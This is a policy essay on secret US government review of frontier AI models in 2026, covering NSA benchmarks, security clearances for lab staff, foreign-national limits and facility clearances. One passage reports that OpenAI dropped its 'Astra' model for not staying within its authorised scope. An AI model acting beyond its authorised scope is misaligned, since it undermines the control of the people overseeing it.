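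Secret rules are hard to correct because outsiders cannot find the mistakes, such as a threshold so low that it catches harmless models, or tests that miss an important kind of attack and let a dangerous model pass. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The NSA may be an excellent judge of a model's abilities, but it is not a neutral one, because it has its own interest in capable hacking models. Defense One reported that the agency has used a version of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, including to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in foreign networks.

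Protect Democracy argues that each model release is reviewed under undisclosed rules that the public can never examine in time to matter. A court might order the rules published a year later, but several generations of models would have gone through review by then.

The complaint about large labs is partly about which companies attended the August meetings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among them. According to Semafor, firms that officials did not brief may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Nolan reports that companies making open-weight models, which anyone can download, have another worry. Because the framework leaves these models out, customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials might include open-weight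 models later.

The framework could also help firms outside it catch up, because they avoid up to 30 days of review. The stronger case for an advantage to large labs is that they know what officials want to see and can prepare for it, while a smaller rival has to guess.

Mitchell reported that defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The security argument for keeping the benchmark secret is fairly easy to infer. If its tasks use real, unpatched software flaws, publishing them would give attackers a list of targets. A foreign intelligence service could use detailed scores to identify which model is most worth stealing, and for what kind of attack. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, which would inflate the scores and, because the tasks involve hacking, could make the models better at it.

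Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

Chilson's distinction seems right. An attacker gains very little from knowing how a company becomes a trusted partner, which officials take part in a review, or what a lab can do if it disagrees with the result. The threshold is a harder case. The exact score would mean little to outsiders who couldn't see the tests, but the government could describe in plain language what a covered model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Labs and critics could debate that description without seeing the tests. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, so the government has been willing to publish test findings, at least about Chinese models.

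The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the benchmark classified and having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the labs they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would help reduce technical errors but would do less to limit the NSA's influence, because the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

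Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. Trahan argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

### Rejected models and the Super Intelligence Task Force

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on December 6 that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". According to the article, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked labs to pause some research relevant to breaking encryption.

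VandeHei does not name the rejected models, date the decisions or give the reasons. The count may include the Anthropic and OpenAI models that officials openly held back in June, or it may consist entirely of models that are not publicly known. It should not include Astra, because OpenAI itself dropped that model in September, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

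Officials may not need a formal power to reject a model under a voluntary scheme. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies take part because they want to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Anthropic's experience in June also showed that the Commerce Department could use export controls against a model already on sale, which would make a lab think hard before refusing a request.

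VandeHei's report is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, the review already works like a licence for some models. Critics such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had warned of this in August, calling the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Secrecy is much harder to defend if the review works this way, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped several dangerous releases or delayed a company they disliked.

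The Super Intelligence Task Force, which Trump announced in October as the "Super Intelligence Force", may decide what happens to the process. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton to lead the task force, since Clayton oversees the NSA among other agencies. The co-chair is Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Curi reported in October that the group would work for 120 days, so it should finish around the end of January 2027.

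Its members disagree about how much oversight they want. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry about slowing the labs down. Kupor opposes fixed rules that could soon be out of date, and has suggested that several agencies might divide AI regulation among themselves.

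By mid-October the group was concentrating on what it could do under current law, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026). If it goes no further, the reviews will still rest on an executive order that creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. A lab that thought the NSA had wrongly labelled its model, or that officials had held the model back for too long, would have to find some other law to sue under.

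## Clearing people, and the effect on a lab's hiring

A classified channel needs officials with clearances to read what a lab sends and lab staff with clearances to read what comes back. A first Top Secret clearance for a company employee currently takes about eight months on average, and only US citizens can get one. The citizenship rule is the bigger obstacle for frontier labs, because they recruit heavily from abroad and waiting doesn't solve the problem.

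### From sponsorship to continuous vetting

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. A person needs a sponsor, either a federal agency or a company that needs them to use classified information for government work. The company must have a facility clearance or be in the process of getting one, so a lab that has never done classified work would have to begin that process first.

The applicant then fills in a questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86, which runs to more than a hundred pages. It asks about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of mental health treatment, often going back seven or ten years. A researcher who has studied in three countries and has co-authors in several more will have a lot to list. The government is introducing a simpler form, but the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance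 Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, counts only about 300 completed copies in the spring quarter. Mistakes also cause delays. Investigators rejected 2.9% of submissions that quarter, for faults such as missing fingerprints, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most background investigations. For a Secret clearance, investigators mainly check criminal, financial, educational and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant, and usually colleagues, friends and neighbours.

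Adjudicators then decide whether the person is eligible under thirteen federal guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, past handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. For example, an American engineer whose parents live in Shanghai can still get a clearance, but adjudicators will ask how close the engineer is to them and whether the Chinese government could use them as leverage. If doubt remains, adjudicators must refuse the clearance.

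Drug use may matter more at a lab than at a typical defence contractor. Some practitioners interviewed for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the think tank Institute for Law & AI, said that certain agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook use from several years ago. The institute worries that these standards disqualify or deter applicants from places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

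Few cases end in refusal. In March 2026 the head of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which handles disputed clearances for company staff, said that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The figure appears in the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where agencies and companies discuss industrial security. It probably overstates a lab's chances of getting its staff cleared, because it includes people who had already passed once and because people who expect to fail often don't apply.

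A successful applicant signs a non-disclosure agreement with no end date before seeing anything classified. Access to the most sensitive intelligence requires a second agreement, which includes a lifelong duty to submit some writings for review. The person still needs a reason to see each file.

After that, the government keeps checking through continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records for new problems and alert security staff. DCSA stopped offering routine periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. About 984,000 enrolments in its system come from industry, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. An unresolved alert can stop someone from joining a new programme, and company representatives complained that they have no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. The Performance Accountability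 Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of alerts awaiting a fuller investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. A cleared researcher with an unresolved alert about a foreign bank account might therefore keep their clearance but be unable to join a new project that requires it.

### Secret, Top Secret, L and Q

The Energy Department calls its clearances access authorisations, and they have two levels, L and Q. They exist because the Atomic Energy Act created a separate legal category, Restricted Data, for nuclear information.

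| Authorisation | Investigation | Information it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Mostly records | Ordinary classified information up to Secret |
| L | Same as Secret | The same, plus Restricted Data at the Confidential level |
| Top Secret | Fuller, with interviews | Ordinary classified information up to Top Secret |
| Q | Same as Top Secret | The same, plus Restricted Data at every level |

An L clearance requires the same level of investigation as Secret, and a Q the same as Top Secret. People often describe them as equivalent, which is misleading for nuclear information because someone with an L cannot read Secret Restricted Data. The Pentagon can give its own cleared staff access to Restricted Data under separate rules.

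The difference would matter under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would put the Energy Department in charge of classified testing. A person who checked a model's answers about bomb design would probably need a Q clearance, but an official who read only the lab's compute figures would not, unless the department required one for everyone in the building. Even with any of the four clearances, a person needs further approval to see intelligence that agencies keep in special compartments.

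Energy Department cases have also moved faster. The department's 2025 figures for its contractors show roughly 150 to 190 days for investigation and decision combined in Top Secret-level cases, and 90 to 110 days in Secret-level ones. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported averages of 227 and 156 days for other companies at the end of that year. Both sets of figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases. A lab that went through the Energy Department might save a month or two, although most of the department's contractors work at long-established nuclear sites and may be easier to investigate than a lab's researchers.

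### How long it takes

The latest official figures divide the wait for company employees into three stages. DCSA presented the figures to the industrial security committee, and ClearanceJobs reported them in September 2026.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

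These are averages for all cases. Older figures left out the slowest tenth, so the rise from 227 to 243 days for Top Secret doesn't show that the process got slower.

Adjudication takes longer than the investigation at both the Secret and Top Secret levels. DCSA had completed a large number of investigations, and the finished files then went to the adjudicators. In March the agency reported an adjudication backlog of about 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level cases.

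This makes quicker investigations less useful than they sound. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reported in June that DCSA was using AI to make "little tiny decisions" that it then passed to a human. The agency may well have cut some steps from months to hours, but the average Top Secret investigation still took 97 days in its next figures. Even an applicant whose investigation finished overnight would then spend an average of four months in adjudication.

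Government-wide times look better, partly because they still leave out the slowest cases. The Performance Accountability Council projected an average of 146 days in the spring quarter for the group that includes Top Secret, against a target of 75, and 82 days for the group that includes Secret, against a target of 40. All these numbers may be inaccurate, because GAO, Congress's audit office, found in December 2025 that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable.

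About 80% of the people agencies vet start work after a preliminary decision, before the final one. In the spring quarter, preliminary decisions took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs and 11 for moderate-risk ones at the agencies that reported. People who start this way still need an interim clearance to read classified files, which the Institute for Law & AI says can save several months. Some agencies grant interim clearances readily, while others restrict holders so tightly that the clearance is of little use.

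The government also has trouble clearing the staff who would read the disclosures. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, an obvious recipient of reports of AI hacking, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A new disclosure programme at CAISI or the Energy Department would have to compete with defence contractors for people who already hold clearances, or wait for its own hires to be cleared.

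### Who can't get a clearance

Only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance, so permanent residents don't qualify, however long they have lived in the United States. Naturalised citizens qualify on the same terms as people born in the country, and a second nationality doesn't automatically rule anyone out.

The exception for non-citizens is the limited access authorisation, which is not a clearance. Under the federal rules for contractors, an agency may grant one in rare cases to a non-citizen with unusual expertise that a particular government contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available. Investigators must also be able to check the person's past ten years. The authorisation covers only specified information, up to Secret, and it excludes:

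- Top Secret information
- Restricted Data, and the related nuclear category called Formerly Restricted Data
- intelligence information
- information about the government's codes and secure communications
- NATO information, with a narrow exception for citizens of member countries
- information that another government supplied in confidence
- anything that US officials have not approved for release to the person's own country

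The last exclusion is the most restrictive. US officials might approve some technical material for release to Britain or Canada, but they are very unlikely to do so for China, Russia or Iran. Because intelligence is also excluded, a British security engineer at a lab could not receive a classified warning about spies trying to break into it. An agency might approve a limited authorisation for one indispensable specialist, but the rule was not meant to cover a large share of a research team.

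Outsiders do not know how large that share is at the frontier labs, because company-level figures are not public. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes people who have since become citizens and Americans who took a degree abroad, so it does not measure the non-citizen share. The same article cites the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS in 2024, had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. A lab could count its own non-citizens in an afternoon, and any government considering classified disclosure should ask for that number first.

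Federal law generally forbids a lab from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents when it hires, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship for the job. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of discriminating against non-citizens through its export-control checks. A lab could reserve a particular post for a citizen because it involves classified work, but it could hardly do the same for every research job just because the government might classify something later.

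Clearance requirements also affect who wants to join a lab. If a lab's most important projects require a clearance, a Canadian or Indian researcher with offers from several companies would reasonably ask which company would let them work on its best models. This would hurt the lab's hiring even if it never turned down a foreign applicant.

### An illustrative team of 40

Suppose that 40 people at a lab work on the research described in a disclosure, and the government classifies the disclosure Top Secret. Suppose too that 16 of them, or 40%, are not US citizens, a share chosen only for illustration. The lab already has a clearance, but nobody on the team does. All 24 citizens apply on the same day, and every application succeeds and takes the average 243 days.

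The comparison with the pace of AI comes from R&D World (2026), which cited one tracker's June count. The median wait for a new frontier model from a leading lab was 49 days in the first months of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

| Time since applying | People with final clearances | People with access if interim clearances take 24 days | New frontier models at one every 49 days |
|---|---|---|---|
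| 1 month | 0 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 0 |
| 3 months | 0 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1 |
| 9 months | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 5 |

The column for interim clearances is optimistic because it uses the average for preliminary decisions and rests on the assumption that the agency grants everyone an interim Top Secret clearance and lets them use it. A real team's result would fall between the two columns. Some applicants would finish well before the average, and others would still be waiting at nine months.

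Frontier AI releases now come an average of 49 days apart, so a Top Secret clearance spans about five release intervals. In 2023, it would have spanned less than one and a half. Reducing bureaucracy would help, but even the government's 75-day target is longer than the current interval.

The delay mostly affects the first disclosure, though. Once the 24 have their clearances, they can work on later disclosures without applying again. The other 16 are still excluded after nine months, and will be for as long as they aren't citizens. If non-citizens made up 20% of the team, eight people would be excluded. At 60%, it would be 24, more than half the team.

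A sensible lab would try to clear only a few people. It could choose five citizens to prepare the disclosure and answer officials' questions, leaving the other 35 to continue their research. This works well for compute figures but badly for a training method whose inventor is one of the 16. The inventor could explain the method to a cleared colleague, as long as the government had not classified the method itself. But if an official then asked a classified question about a flaw in it, the colleague could not pass the question on to the one person who might know the answer.

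### Borrowing outside experts

The government could instead bring researchers in for short periods. Most of the people who understand frontier models work outside it, and the Institute for Law & AI looked at how quickly agencies could recruit them in an emergency, such as the theft of a model's weights. It identified three promising ways to hire them, each with an awkward limit:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, but not from for-profit companies, which rules out most frontier labs.
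- Appointments as experts or consultants are open to lab employees, who may not do work that an agency's regular staff already do.
- Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules, includes one for critical needs. It allows only 60 days of work in any 12 months.

Even these quicker hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and clearances can add to that. People who already have a clearance may also have to wait when they change agencies. A transfer within the Pentagon takes about two days. A transfer between agencies can take weeks or months, according to experts the institute interviewed, because one agency may not accept another's judgement about, say, past drug use.

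Conflicts of interest are a harder problem for reading disclosures than for responding to a crisis. Lab employees often hold shares in their company. An agency can designate a temporary recruit as a special government employee for up to 130 days a year, which loosens some ethics rules and lets the recruit keep drawing a lab salary. But criminal law still bars the recruit from work that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. An Anthropic engineer who assessed OpenAI's newest training method would come close to breaking this law, and might break it. OpenAI would also have good reason to object, since the engineer would return to Anthropic knowing the method.

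The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps of AI experts who would get their clearances in advance, train together and keep their normal jobs until an emergency. The institute also suggests paying contractors a retainer so that they can start at once. The clearances would be cheap, since a Top Secret investigation costs the government a little over $5,000, a small fraction of an AI researcher's salary.

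A reserve seems like a good way to get help when something has gone badly wrong, but not to read monthly reports about compute and automation. That work needs permanent officials who can compare this month's numbers with last month's and who don't own shares in the companies that send them.

### The June 2026 letter

The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that the government can restrict a lab's foreign staff without classifying anything or requiring clearances. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security told the company that it needed a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Under export law, a release to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" and is treated as an export to that person's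 home country.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. It also had to cut off some of its own researchers. The company said in a statement quoted by DW that the order covered foreigners in the country and abroad, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30.

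The order lasted only 18 days, but it took away tools that Anthropic's foreign researchers used in their work. The department withdrew it only for those two models, and the withdrawal doesn't prevent another letter about the next one. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

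Classification would shut more people out of a disclosure than the June letter shut out of the models. Under the export rules, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum do not generally count as foreign persons. A researcher with a green card could therefore have kept using Mythos 5 under the terms of the letter, but could not have got a clearance.

A week before the letter, the White House had issued a friendlier policy. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. It listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help the agencies might offer. The memorandum could let a lab check a foreign employee against the intelligence agencies' information and then keep that employee on sensitive work. The letter removed such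 an employee from that work without any check. It is hard to see how a lab could have planned its hiring around both.

### Nationality limits or risk-based vetting

The case for limits by nationality is stronger than many researchers admit. A foreign government has more ways to pressure someone whose family, property and passport are within its reach, and Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. US investigators can't easily check records in Beijing or interview an applicant's former neighbours there. A nationality rule is also quick and inexpensive to apply, and it doesn't require a lab to judge anyone's character.

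The prosecution of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer accused of taking the company's AI chip files, partly supports this argument, because Ding is a Chinese national and a ban on Chinese staff would have kept him away from the files. But much narrower checks might also have caught what prosecutors described. They said he copied material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned it into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. They also said he took a senior role at a Chinese start-up without telling Google, and that a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China. A review of outside business ties or better monitoring of uploads could have stopped him, and either would also work against an American.

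Manning, Snowden, Teixeira and Schulte, who all took classified material, were US citizens with clearances. Anthony Levandowski, another Google engineer, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from its self-driving car project, in a case that involved no foreign state. Competitors are among the people a lab most wants to keep out, so a rule based only on citizenship leaves a large part of the problem unaddressed.

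Citizenship is also a rough measure of how much pressure a foreign state can put on someone. A researcher from China who becomes a US citizen may still have parents living there. Clearance applicants have to answer questions about their parents, but a lab that checked only for a US passport would miss this source of pressure.

Labs' recent experience suggests that they also have to check whether applicants are who they claim to be. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the company is a target for people "seeking employment under false identities". Anthropic also warns in the filing that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. A nationality rule will not stop a spy with a convincing false American identity, and labs cannot detect later pressure on staff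 if they check them only at hiring.

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, reported in October that researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access after an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI. Labs have begun to build such controls, using measures that don't require security clearances. OpenAI has hired people from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, while Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff for risks. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where its superintelligence team works.

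Just Security proposes matching this kind of vetting to the damage a person's access could do. Most employees would be checked for immigration status and against government watchlists. People who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their officials, and business interests there. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks modelled on the clearance guidelines. The lab would log prompts to its internal models and their answers, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file.

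Arms export rules provide a precedent. They allow some transfers to foreign employees of approved companies if the employer screens for substantive contacts with countries of concern. Under these rules, nationality alone does not determine whether a transfer is allowed.

California law complicates the plan because a lab that hires an outside firm to investigate a worker must tell the worker what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive part of the check under the June memorandum, keep the file and send the lab only a recommendation.

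That would solve the lab's legal problem by shifting it to the employee. A secret recommendation can be wrong, and the clearance system provides some evidence of how often. When the government wants to deny a company employee's clearance, it must write out its reasons, and lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals check them. In one year they reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90, or about 9%, as factually or legally inaccurate. An employee who lost a job at a lab over a secret recommendation would have no such review unless someone created one. Any vetting scheme under the memorandum should let employees contest the result, even if they cannot see every source.

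Some foreign nationals would run into legal limits whatever the vetting found. A lab can apply for a licence to share controlled technology with a particular employee, but must keep the employee away from that technology while it waits. Under the arms rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security accepts that labs may have to exclude them from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but argues that they could still do general work with the models.

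Vetting by risk rather than by nationality seems the better rule for most of a lab's staff. It covers Americans, it can respond to changes after hiring, and it doesn't drive away researchers who could then take what they know to a competitor abroad. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it consists mainly of famous cases and no lab has published theft rates for citizens and non-citizens with similar access. For the few people who could steal a model's weights, a cautious lab might reasonably consider nationality among other factors.

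After this kind of vetting, a lab may trust a Canadian researcher with its most valuable training method, but the vetting cannot give that researcher a clearance. If the government then classified the method, the researcher could lose the right to read a description of their own work.

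## Clearing a company and building secure facilities

A researcher with a Top Secret clearance can't read classified files at work unless the government has also cleared the company. Officials call this second approval a facility clearance, although it covers the company as a legal entity and not a particular building. Thousands of defence suppliers have one. A frontier lab would find most of the steps to get one tedious but manageable, though its foreign ties and its computers would cause serious problems.

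### From sponsor to inspection

The National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993, governs how companies protect the government's classified information. Five agencies oversee it: the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Most companies deal with DCSA, the Pentagon agency that also investigates people. The rules for companies are in 32 CFR Part 117, the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). (The eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

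*Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the manual's section on clearing companies in the eCFR, requires a government agency or an already cleared company to sponsor a company by requesting its clearance. A company cannot apply for itself, and the work must require access to classified information. The sponsor can make the request while the company is still bidding.

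The agency must also write down what is secret. Its classification specification, usually a form called the DD 254, states the level of the information, where the company may read or store it, what the company may say about the work, and which officials can interpret the rules. The company can ask questions or challenge a classification. For a lab, this could be the most important document in the process, because it would show whether the secret part was one benchmark or a whole line of research. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, found in its *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) that agencies rarely supply the form while companies are still preparing their bids.

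The person in charge of the company, its security officer and the official responsible for countering insider threats then need clearances. DCSA can require clearances for other people with influence over the company, such as a majority shareholder, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. The company also declares its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, and DCSA won't clear the company until the two have dealt with any ties that concern the agency.

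If the company will keep classified material on its own premises, DCSA must also approve its safeguards. Inspectors then return periodically to check, among other things, that the company has given access to as few employees as the work allows and that the agency approved anything the company published about a classified contract.

DCSA charges no fee to clear a company, but the company pays for its own security staff, locks and computers. Jones writes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers, that the agency says it cannot provide a timeline. The published deadlines mostly apply to the company, which has 20 days after DCSA accepts the sponsorship to send its documents and 45 days to submit its managers' clearance applications and fingerprints. According to DCSA figures that Jones cites, the agency returns 67% of the 1,500 to 1,700 packages it receives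 each year, often because of a faulty ownership chart or a vague answer about foreign ties.

### Foreign ownership, control or influence

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to steer its decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The companion rules for agencies, the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), define "foreign interest" to include anyone who isn't a US citizen or national. A founder with a green card who owns a fifth of a Californian lab is therefore a foreign interest.

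The remedy depends mainly on how much say the foreign owner has.

| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Holds shares but cannot name a director | Board resolution | The board certifies each year that the owner is shut out of classified information |
| Can name a director but does not control the company | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen from outside joins the board |
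| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board, and access to Top Secret information usually needs a separate national interest finding |
| Controls the company but gives up its vote | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares |

Every arrangement except the board resolution also requires a permanent security committee of the board, a yearly meeting with DCSA and a yearly compliance report. DCSA can add a plan to separate computer networks, or one that uses badges, escorts and separate work areas to keep non-citizens from information they may not see. Foreign influence can also come from customers and lenders, so a company may have to restructure a loan or reduce its income from abroad.

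MITRE reports that review and mitigation commonly take 40 weeks or more, longer than the 243 days an average Top Secret clearance takes. The 40-week figure comes from companies' own accounts, and only five of the 105 organisations in the study were newcomers to defence work, the group most like a frontier lab. In its plan for the next two years, DCSA (2026) aims to vet 90% of companies within 14 days of receiving their papers and the rest within 30, and to put any necessary mitigation in place in an average of 45 days. If MITRE's figure is typical, DCSA would have to work several times faster to meet these targets.

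The Pentagon also wants to review the foreign ownership of contractors on unclassified work. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) describes a draft rule from May that would make many of these contractors disclose their owners to DCSA and, if necessary, mitigate foreign influence. A lab that sells an ordinary chatbot to the military might have to go through this part of the process even if it never handles classified information.

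### Access without storage

A facility clearance lets a company's cleared staff see classified information but does not let the company keep any. About 5,000 cleared facilities, 40% of the total, hold no classified material, according to GAO figures that Jones cites. Their staff read such material at a government site or at another company's.

This "non-possessing" clearance would suit a lab that needs classified access only occasionally. A few employees could travel to a government building, read the NSA's assessment of their model, and discuss it with the people who wrote it. The lab wouldn't have to build a secure facility. But the employees couldn't take classified notes back to the office or reproduce a classified test on the lab's own computers.

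The government is trying to make such visits easier. In September the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced roughly 50 mobile SCIFs for suppliers without their own secure rooms. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that a company would still need a facility clearance to use one for classified work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposes a similar pilot, in which small firms, newcomers and universities would share accredited commercial space.

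### SCIFs, classified networks and training clusters

Only certain intelligence has to stay in a SCIF. A company can lock ordinary Secret or Top Secret papers in an approved safe or vault, and can keep equipment too large for a safe or vault in a guarded "closed area". If a lab's disclosure were classified Top Secret but drew on no compartmented intelligence, the lab could store its copy without building a SCIF.

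A SCIF has to meet the intelligence agencies' construction rules. Its walls must keep conversations from being heard outside, its doors need approved locks and alarms, and officials check whether equipment inside could leak signals. Phones aren't allowed inside. An accrediting official reviews the plans before construction and approves the finished room before anyone uses it. The government doesn't appear to publish an average cost or building time. MITRE calls accreditation times "uneven and unpredictable", and says that companies build duplicate rooms because agencies are reluctant to accept each other's approvals.

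Computers need their own authorisation. The company writes a security plan covering the hardware, software, users and connections, and officials approve the system before it handles anything classified. The system can't have an ordinary internet connection. Staff bring in software and data through controlled transfers, and anything going out needs a review in case it contains classified information.

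Moving a ten-page report to an approved computer and leaving it there is a minor inconvenience. Moving a finished model is harder, but labs have done it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, but the receiving site also needs enough chips to run it. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research.

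A training cluster poses a different problem because people change it all day. Researchers edit code, add data, install outside software and start new experiments. Parts also fail often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, most of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. In a classified building, every repair would need a cleared technician or an escort, and a failed drive that had held classified data could not simply go back to the manufacturer. The citizenship rule for clearances would also exclude much of the research team.

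The lab would also have to keep the classified cluster separate from the rest of its work. If a researcher on the classified side found a bug in code that both sides used, the fix would need a review before the commercial side could use it. A lab could avoid this by keeping the classified cluster small, or by classifying everything and giving up its ordinary business.

Partial security measures also carry risks. CSIS warns that putting commercial AI work close to nuclear research creates "grey zones", where a hacker who only wants a company's model might seem to be probing nuclear systems. The United States could respond much more forcefully to this than to ordinary industrial espionage. CSIS also expects attackers to turn to less protected partners as the national laboratories become harder to break into.

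### A lab with foreign investors and a rented cloud

A hypothetical lab has its headquarters in San Francisco, research offices in London and Tokyo, and customers in dozens of countries. It rents a training cluster from a cloud company. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund owns 6% of the lab and can name a director. None of this is unusual. OpenAI has raised money from Abu Dhabi's MGX and Japan's SoftBank, and Anthropic has raised money from Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority.

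The Commerce Department could sponsor the lab so that its staff could work with a classified benchmark. Commerce doesn't clear companies, so DCSA would do the vetting under an agreement between Commerce and the Defense Department. The lab would meet the first legal requirements if it were incorporated and located in the United States. Its chief executive would also need a clearance. If the chief executive were a Canadian citizen, the application could not proceed until the lab changed its leadership or structure.

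Foreign ownership would cause the first long delay. Because the fund can name a director, the lab would probably need a security control agreement, which puts a cleared outsider on the board. This is one of the milder remedies and doesn't limit what classified information the company may access. But the lab would also have to explain its foreign contracts and income, and Jones reports that vague answers about contracts are the most common problem with the form that gets a package returned. Temporary clearance probably wouldn't help, since DCSA's handbook for companies rules it out while foreign ownership is unresolved.

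After DCSA approved the agreement, the lab would still have to report, within 30 days, any significant change in who influences the company. Each large funding round could bring such a change. In March, industry representatives asked for more time to report, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026). A lab that raises money twice a year would probably face this deadline much more often than an established defence supplier.

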